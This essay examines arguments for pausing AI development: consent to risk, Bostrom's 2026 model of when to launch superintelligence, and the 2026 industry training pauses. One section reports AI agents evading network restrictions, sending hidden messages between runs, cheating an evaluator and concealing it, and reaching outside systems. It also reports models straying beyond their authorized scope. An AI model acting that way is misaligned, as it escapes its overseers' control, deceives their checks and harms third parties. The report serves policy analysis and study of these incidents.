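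Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says people need three abilities to develop advanced AI safely. They have to learn how to make new capabilities safe, how to judge the remaining risk, and how to hold development back when necessary. A ban by itself provides only the last. Scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe, as the Statement requires, only after a lot of progress on the other two.

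### The patients who never agreed to wait

A woman dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure never agreed to a ban. If building superintelligence requires the consent of the people it would affect, she can ask why banning it doesn't require hers.

Campaigners can answer that the disease is killing her, and that people who decline to build a machine aren't doing anything to her. As with Andreessen's charge of murder, this is a better defence for a company that chooses to stop than for a government that stops a company that wants to continue.

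A better answer is that she may risk her own life, but not other people's without their consent. She may take an experimental drug that has a 10% chance of killing her. But if the drug would work only if it were put in the city's water supply, she would have no right to put it there, even if it were just as likely to benefit everyone who drank it. The argument from consent applies to superintelligence because nobody has found a way to launch one that puts only volunteers at risk.

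The ban may also harm her less than she fears, because it would still allow the AI tools that the Future of Life Institute says may bring unprecedented health. One of those tools might find her cure. But if nothing short of a superintelligence could find it in time, the ban would take away her chance of being cured.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the woman has any real chance of rescue. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that people who rush to collect the benefits will get "nothing, and worse than nothing". If they are right, she loses nothing by waiting. But their argument depends on the odds, so a reader who thinks a launch today has an 80% chance of going well can't rely on it.

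For that reader, she has a serious complaint. She may die because her healthy neighbors refuse, and if the risk to them were one in a billion, refusing would be monstrous. So the argument from consent needs a risk threshold below which her need for rescue overrides their objection, but it doesn't include one.

### Would a consent rule forbid everything?

Critics can further object that if everyone had a veto over every risk, people could do very little. Airliners occasionally crash into houses whose owners never agreed to the flight path, and cooks start fires that spread to the flat next door. Requiring everyone's consent would even forbid the ban on superintelligence, since some people would die because of the ban without having agreed to it.

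Few defenders of consent think each person should be able to veto every small risk. Under Hansson's proposal, people may impose risks on others as part of a fair system, so a homeowner can accept the rules of aviation without approving each flight. Actual agreement becomes more necessary as a risk gets larger, harder to escape and harder to undo. Superintelligence could be extreme in all three ways, so a consent rule strict enough to stop it might still allow aviation.

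Physicists faced a similar question during the Second World War, when some worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said they would have gone ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million. Others involved in the work later said there was no such threshold, because calculations had shown that ignition was impossible. If Compton remembered correctly, a handful of scientists secretly set this limit for everyone. A 10% risk would be about 33,000 times as large as the one he described.

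Governments later stopped imposing a smaller risk of this kind. Nuclear tests in the open air spread fallout across countries that had no part in them, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop such tests. Protests in many countries had some effect on that decision, though the three governments didn't hold a referendum of everyone downwind.

Elected governments can consent on behalf of their own citizens. But most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, which together have only about a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese don't choose their government in free elections. If both governments approved the launch of a superintelligence, a farmer in Kenya would still have had no say. A treaty with many members would come closer to giving him one, though any treaty has to deal with countries that refuse to join.

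The consent argument seems to require every company to stop immediately, whatever its rivals do. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause but argues against the idea that each company must stop alone. Whether a company should stop alone depends on what its rivals would do, which is a separate objection to slowing down.

### Would a ban ever end?

The most direct attack on a halt is *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026. It argues that a pause now would probably mean never building superintelligence, and that this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The essay reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to say "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

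The argument starts from the assumption that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power. They get more as computing becomes cheaper, which happens slowly, or as investors spend more, which has happened very fast. Investors spend because they expect rapid progress, and their spending produces that progress. wolajacy thinks a pause would break this cycle, and that investors who had lost confidence would be hard to win back. The field would enter an "AI winter", a period of scarce funding, and would rely on cheaper computing alone for more computing power.

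This account plausibly explains why progress might be slow after a pause, but not why it would never resume. Suppose the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years. A training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $1 billion after about eight years and $100 million after about seventeen, which a university could afford. The account also gives little weight to better algorithms, which have recently contributed almost as much to progress as computing power. And investors came back after earlier AI winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s.

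A law could slow AI development for longer than a loss of confidence among investors would. The 2023 signatories wrote that society had already paused other dangerous technologies, but the pauses they cited varied in how long they lasted. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in 2017. Human cloning, another example, is still illegal in dozens of countries about thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep.

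Few people badly want a cloned baby, though, whereas billions would buy a cure for ageing. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, makes this point about AI in general. She thinks humanity is unlikely to stop and then not restart for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares worrying about this to a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She also asks why people trust their present selves so much more than their future ones to make this decision.

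Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds, but they reject the choice between now and never, and want people to take the time to do it properly. wolajacy could reply that a halt sincerely meant to be temporary might still become permanent. Alexander writes that supporters of a global pause hope it would last for decades, and that one version of the plan would "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, so a determined minority of scientists might block the end of the ban, much as Hanson feared for the long reflection.

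The hardwired pause avoids some of these problems, because it would last for about ten years and chip factories would still have something to sell. Legislators could also write a law that expires every ten years unless renewed. But this would reverse the burden of proof that the campaigners wanted, because the campaigners would have to win every renewal vote, while the developers would need to win only one.

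## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In February 2026, Nick Bostrom reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, nine months before wolajacy did the same. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he pointed out that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway within decades, and he calculated how long these people should wait before launching it. In 2003 he had argued that safety matters far more than speed once we count future people, but here he counts only people who already exist. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book, already includes the point that counting only existing people favors speed.

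Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. If the patient does nothing, his chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and he can expect to live only several more months. Bypass surgery might kill him or give him many healthy years. If a better surgeon is likely to become available soon, he has a reason to wait, but he may die first. In Bostrom's model, safety research corresponds to the better surgeon.

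### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model allows only two choices, launching today or never launching. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

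(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence does less for health. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, people should accept a risk of up to 33%, or 67% if the 60 years were also twice as good.

The 97% figure is so high mainly because the alternative is never to launch. A heart patient who had to choose between an operation today and no operation ever might reasonably accept terrible odds, but he would be foolish to accept them if a safer operation was coming next year.

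### The best time to launch

To find the best delay, Bostrom needs five quantities:

- t is the number of years until the launch.
- m₀ is the hazard rate before the launch, a person's yearly chance of dying. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the speed at which safety research reduces that chance. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly reduction makes r about 0.105.

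After t years the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt), and a person now alive has a chance of e^(−m₀t) of still being alive. That person's remaining life expectancy is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

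At the best launch date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E(t). Setting the slope of E(t) to zero and cancelling the common factors gives

p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

and solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best plan is to launch immediately.

The left side of the first equation is the risk at launch, and the starting risk, p₀, doesn't appear on the right side. The starting risk therefore affects how long people should wait but not how much risk they should accept at launch, unless it is already low enough to launch immediately. When risk falls by 10% a year, the right side is about 0.19, so people should wait until the risk falls to about 19%. That takes about 0.7 years from a starting risk of 20%, 9.4 years from 50%, and 13.8 years from 80%.

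When the risk of a failed launch is 19%, another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have lived to enjoy a successful launch without the delay. That loss, about 2% of people, cancels out the gain from the lower risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
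|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety research can both shorten the best wait before launch. Fast research soon removes most of the risk it can, while slow research reduces risk too little to justify the deaths during a longer wait. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's published table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.

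If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching today gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910. Never launching gives only 40 years, so most of the benefit comes from launching at all.

### How much the answer depends on the death rate

Some commenters on LessWrong thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. When risk falls by 10% a year, replacing it with a million years raises the risk at which people should launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%, so the formula doesn't support one commenter's argument that a million years would make immediate launch the best choice in nearly every case. The threshold changes more if a successful launch gives people only 60 years, in which case they should wait until the risk is about 6%.

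The assumed death rate is more important. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are fairly young, so their deaths will mostly come later.

With the actual death rate of about 0.76% a year, the same formula puts the launch at the point where the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is then about 20 years instead of 9.4, and if it starts at 20%, about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay for people now alive is somewhere between the shorter and longer waits, because their death rate will rise as they age. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend partly on a simplification that exaggerates how many people will die in the next few years.

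Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. People who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

For example, in the yes-or-no case, a selfish developer who faced a 99% chance of killing everyone, himself included, would never launch. If someone gave him a technique that cut the risk to 90%, he would launch, and everyone else's risk would rise from zero to 90%.

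### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

If people discount each future year by 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years they can expect anyway are worth about 18. Launching therefore offers less than twice what they already have, instead of 35 times as much, so they should be more careful. In Bostrom's table, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, they should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately.

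Superintelligence might also make life better, which is a reason to launch sooner. But even the prospect of an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately at every level of risk, because people only get that life if the launch succeeds. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should wait until it reaches about 34% with a 3% discount rate, or 19% without discounting. So when the later life is far better, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, because people who discount the future value that life less the longer they have to wait for it.

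Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. To allow for this, Bostrom makes each extra year of life worth less than the one before, as Jones did with consumption. He uses a fairly mild curvature of 0.26, taken from studies in health economics. Someone with that curvature would refuse the coin toss but accept a risk of immediate death of up to about 40% to double their remaining life. Anyone who would refuse that risk should wait longer than Bostrom's figures suggest.

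The next table adds these complications one at a time, with risk falling by 10% a year throughout.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Add a later life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Add aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

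The three complications partly cancel out. With all three included, people who start at a risk of 50% or 80% should launch once it falls to about 21%, a slightly higher level than in the simplest version.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

These calculations assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom makes the model more realistic by dividing the wait into two parts, the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

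Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which safety methods will still work. Once they have AGI, they can run it in a confined setting, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and then 2% a year. A system that starts with a 20% risk would reach about 14% after the first stage and 10% after the second. The next five years would lower the risk by only about two more points, so the best pause lasts about 1.3 years.

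If people can also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan is often to get there sooner. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years to build, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. In Bostrom's calculation, people do best to build AGI immediately if they can, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26%. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people instead took the full ten years and then paused, they could reduce the risk to about 16%, but at his assumed death rate more than a fifth of the people now alive would die before AGI arrived.

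Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the time to AGI very much, since it depends largely on technical difficulty and competition. Company leaders or governments may have more control over a pause just before deployment.

A system could escape or be stolen while its makers are still testing it, but the case for a late pause assumes that all of the danger comes at launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts both the danger of having a powerful model in the world and the danger of moving to a stronger one. He considers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In his model, the chance of permanently losing control of AI during this period is 75% at full speed.

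Pausing for a year at the start and moving the computing power for capability research to safety research lowers this to 15%. A late pause is worse because people have to live with a more dangerous model during the pause, and because the new knowledge comes too late to prevent some of the danger.

Gan finds that a late start is clearly better only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and earlier safety knowledge also loses value. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the earlier knowledge stops being useful by the end of the period, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. Even then, the late pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. These numbers come from a forecasting group's judgements, so they aren't conclusive. But they show that Bostrom's case for a late pause depends both on a productive final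 stage and on researchers keeping the system safely confined while they study it.

### Letting tests decide

People would also learn during the pause how dangerous the system was. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that they start with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

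Even a test this crude is informative. If a system is equally likely to have a 5% or an 80% risk, passing one test raises the chance that it is the safer kind from 50% to about 83%, and failing lowers it to about 6%. But such tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, a difference that would still mean hundreds of millions more deaths on average.

With tests, people can launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly. He notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, which a company that has announced a release date may be unwilling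 to do.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date for the average person isn't the best date for everybody. Under Bostrom's basic formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a woman of eighty with about ten years left should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%. Her grandson of twenty, with about sixty years left, should want to wait nearly thirteen years, until it is 13%, by which time she would probably be dead.

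A grandmother may not want what the formula recommends, because she may care more about her grandson's life than her own. Bostrom accepts this but points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

People with hard lives also have less to lose and more to gain from launching superintelligence. Poor countries have younger populations, which is a reason for them to wait longer, but Bostrom notes that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore generally favor an earlier launch than people who count everyone's benefits equally.

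It is harder to say whether old people count as badly off, because they have few years left but have already had many. Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty unless they receive a treatment, but there is only one dose. He doesn't think the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view the young could lose much from a failed launch while the old have little at stake, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue extra years of old age when they imagine them with today's illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in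 exchange for excellent health.

The argument from poverty also assumes that poor people would receive the treatments. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and nothing to the rest, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and the acceptable risk in the yes-or-no case would be 77%. But nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit, and they would probably include most of the poor. Hurrying for their sake therefore first requires a credible plan for sharing the benefits.

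### What if medicine improves first?

Better medicine would reduce the number of people who die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a very safe launch, because fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at today's death rates.

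Several LessWrong commenters thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely advances in longevity research were. Others mentioned cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, because it might let people wait for superintelligence without losing their chance of a long life. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but that longevity research had been slow and hardly anyone signed up for cryonics.

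If those obstacles are mostly a matter of money and effort, spending more to remove them could save lives and make it easier to wait for a safer launch. But near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people design biological weapons. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise, which favors a shorter pause.

### How a pause could backfire

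A pause that looks best in the model could still do harm in practice. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen:

- **Lost credibility.** If a pause comes too early, people may refuse another when they need it. If nobody heeds the warnings and no disaster follows, people may ignore later warnings too.
- **Useless rules.** Companies may spend their time on paperwork that slows useful products and does nothing about the main danger.
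- **Relocation.** Developers may work in secret or move to less careful countries. If the military is exempt, more of the work may go into weapons.
- **Conflict.** Countries may cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating. Campaigning for a pause may intensify the race or lead some people to violence, and AI companies may sideline their safety researchers in response.
- **Hard times.** A recession may leave people more pessimistic and more willing to fight over what remains.
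- **Longer exposure.** People have to live for longer with dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.
- **Excessive control.** Governments may build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, or turn a short pause into a permanent ban.
- **A sudden jump.** Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends.

The last danger is often called overhang. Suppose a government bans large training runs for three years, while better chips and algorithms make the most powerful possible run ten times as powerful each year. When the ban ends, a developer could immediately start a run a thousand times as powerful as the last one. Without the ban, people could have learned from two intermediate generations of systems.

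But developers don't have to use the extra computing power for a jump. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that paused for a year could then follow its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could use much of the rest for safety research, though making sure that it did would be harder than announcing a pause. Stopping the production of training chips, as in the hardwired pause, would also leave a smaller stockpile of chips.

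A pause could become permanent if people kept postponing the launch, and Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who always finds the water too cold today. His model doesn't have this problem as long as safety keeps improving, though one commenter thought that rerunning it a year later would give the same delay. A year into a 9.4-year wait, the risk is lower, and the formula gives 8.4 more years. But the people in charge might well keep finding reasons to wait if research stalled, or if they were always healthy and comfortable.

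Another commenter called most of the list straw men, and said a pause might have been too early in 2023 but was unlikely to be in 2026. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. It is more useful as a set of requirements for anyone designing a pause. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He also says calls for a pause might do some good even if they fail, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

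### The people the model leaves out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future people and never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He calls Bostrom's statement that the paper adopts the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom encourage haste and then say he was only working out what one view implies.

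Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When he posted it on LessWrong, he added that he had planned a second analysis, about minimizing existential risk, which might never get done. But he also writes that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without limiting the claim to one moral view. A minister who read only the abstract could easily take it as advice to hurry. Häggström says the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares.

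Häggström's other objection applies even if only existing people count. The model measures the length and quality of their lives, but many people also want their children to outlive them, and many would hate the idea of humanity ending even after their own deaths. Häggström thinks ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. A LessWrong commenter similarly complained that in the surgery analogy, a planner decides on the operation without asking what the patient wants.

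Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but thought those about humanity's survival belonged in a separate analysis. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to counting all possible future people equally, since they spend little on the distant future and leave it large debts. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. This seems right, and the analysis should count existing people's desire for humanity to continue because it is one of their preferences.

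Some readers welcomed the paper. One argued that if we give full weight to every possible future person, the billions of people now alive hardly count, and that blocking a cure harms the patients who die without it. But he admitted that his case for going faster depended largely on his belief that the risk was low. Another commenter worried that a failed launch might leave many people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The model gives a failed launch a value of zero, so if outcomes like that were likely, people should wait longer. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and in that case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment.

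### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

One commenter tested the yes-or-no case with a different offer, in which killing 97% of humanity would give the other 3% another 1,400 years of life. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so by the same calculation we should accept, though almost everyone would call this mass murder.

The commenter then argued that a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than the mass murder, because the 3% who survived the murder could have children and rebuild, whereas the launch would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the murder to the launch, and if they find the murder horrible, they should reject the launch too. The same comparison applies to a launch with a 19% risk of killing everyone, which in the model is equivalent to the certain death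 of 19% of humanity.

Bostrom replied that the simple case shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to say that it makes a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery would give everyone an equal chance but leave them with very unequal lives. The inequality is a real difference, since everyone dies together in a failed launch. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because a developer who launches a machine that may well kill everyone is doing much more than allowing technology to advance.

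Another commenter asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best plan for existing people gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years and a 19% risk of extinction. If they accepted about 820 years instead, they could wait nearly twenty years and launch at a risk of about 6%. This fairly small sacrifice would remove about two thirds of the risk to future generations.

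## The 2026 training pauses and the proposals to pace the frontier

Bostrom's model assumes that someone can wait. In the second half of 2026, the two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back parts of their work, mostly for a few weeks at a time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the whole industry should slow down too, and by the end of November he was asking for a law requiring it.

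### The July attack and the pauses that followed

In a July open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", the employees called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research.

The same month, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a UN scientific panel's September account. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training runs and security tests got round network restrictions, sent messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers had noticed some of the traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the agents' message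 board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and got into the systems of real organizations.

Both companies responded by stopping particular kinds of work. These included pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The August entries below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the September entries from Associated Press and Reuters reports, and the November entries from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

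| Company and month | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
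| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No date |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its pretraining delay, and that it would extend the delay if its security and alignment work wasn't good enough by January.

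A developer can evidently stop much of its work at short notice. OpenAI announced its broad September pause about five days after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Pausing didn't ruin the companies that did it, and Anthropic had a record-breaking stock market debut in November. But each company that paused kept other work going. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and Google, which announced no comparable pause, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

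A six-week delay may also slow progress by less than six weeks. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give, then a run that starts six weeks late gets about 14% more out of the same chips. Anthropic might recover some of the lost time that way, though less if it did move its best people to safety work.

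### Amodei's two reasons

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, begins with the harm that delay can do. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still thinks companies have to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, for two reasons.

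The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and in November METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI can yet design its own successor unaided, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

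Outside measurements are less dramatic. The research institute Epoch AI keeps an index of frontier capabilities, and in its September 2026 update the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An index that ends in September could easily miss a change that began in the summer. The two findings are also compatible, because "twice as fast" compares Anthropic's progress with what it would be without AI help. If research has become twice as hard, that help only keeps progress at its old speed. Amodei's first reason is therefore better evidence that humans are doing less of the work than that the work is going much faster.

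His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

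That forecast is only his worry, and he doesn't show how he arrived at the dates. The timeline of the incident supports him better. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its engineers had first seen in May, which is a strong reason for it not to make its agents much more capable every two months.

Amodei thinks the six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have done much with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Bostrom's case for a late pause rests on the same idea. Both arguments have the same weakness, since models are already dangerous by the time they are worth studying.

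### From three steps to a speed limit

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
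3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but then suggested something much weaker than Amodei's proposal. He said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

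Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details of his five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
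3. Every frontier company has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to advance later frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators can stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability if its safety hasn't improved to match.

The law would apply only to frontier companies. American states could add stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he would let an expert agency set the thresholds.

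The waiting period is the most original of the five, and it addresses whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, which Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* calls the biggest question in the debate. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It sets a minimum length for each step in an intelligence explosion. With a 90-day wait, a chain of models, each helping to build the next, could advance at most about four steps a year, however fast the machines worked. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out, it could advance up to 26.

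The limit would hardly affect a company whose models take a year to build, and it would restrict progress more as the feedback loop got faster. So it would do little harm if an explosion isn't coming. But somebody has to decide which models are "much more capable". A company could train ten models, each 10% better than the last by some measure, and end up with one about 2.6 times as good without making a big jump. It could also describe capability research as safety research, because a tool that helps engineers find a model's mistakes often helps them build a better model.

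Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise about safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but points out that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if that belief were false. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every country. Such a pause would remove the first reason, and Amodei would have to rely on the other two.

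### What the extra time has to achieve

Amodei hopes slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks this could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if people use the time for alignment.

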